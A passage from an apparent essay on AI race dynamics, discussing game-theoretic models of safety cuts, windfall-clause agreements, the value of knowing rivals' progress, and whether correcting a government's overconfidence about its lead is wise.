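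An accurate view of the gap can also make a bargain possible. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends Armstrong's model with an agreement that the winner will give part of its profits to good causes. This makes losing less bad, so the firms have less reason to cut safety.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. In Armstrong's model, the leader's safety is the gap divided by enmity, or 0.4, and its expected payoff is also 0.4. Suppose both firms then agree to give away 71% of the prize, and each values the donation 60% as much as keeping the money. The leader can then be fully safe, and its expected payoff rises to 0.71. But if it had wrongly believed its lead was 0.5 or more, it would have refused to sign, because it would have expected full safety and a payoff of 1 without any agreement.

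Bova and colleagues found that firms are often more willing to sign an agreement when they know everyone's capability. The exceptions are mostly very dangerous races, where firms have strong reasons to sign anyway. A leader that really is far enough ahead to be fully safe gains nothing by signing, but it doesn't need the agreement to make it careful.

Rivals who want to slow down together need to know quickly when the other has stopped. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favor slowing down if their competitors did too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in that position. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If the news arrives too slowly, both may keep going until disaster strikes. Knowing a rival's latest test score doesn't solve this problem, because a firm can stop at any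 score.

Even this kind of transparency can backfire. When the firms only partly trust each other, getting news somewhat faster can lead each to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops early. If news arrives even faster, an early stop becomes possible again.

### The case against correcting it

One clear reason for caution in the models is that two rivals who discover they are nearly level may both cut safety. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds a danger the models leave out. A nuclear-armed state that sees itself losing might treat the loss as a threat to its existence and respond with extreme measures, possibly nuclear ones. Uncertainty about who is ahead discourages such gambles and gives both sides a reason to cooperate. On this view, it might be safer to leave an overconfident government unaware that it is losing.

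That is a serious argument against telling a desperate government exactly how far behind it is, but it doesn't justify leaving overconfidence alone, because a government that is sure it will win doesn't feel the uncertainty that is supposed to restrain it. A devil's advocate who gets officials to widen their estimate from "six months ahead" to "anywhere from two months behind to eight ahead" adds to that uncertainty, while a precise test that shows they are eight months behind removes it. If the argument is right, correcting overprecision is safer than revealing the exact gap, and the people who run the tests should think about what a losing side will do with the result before they publish it.
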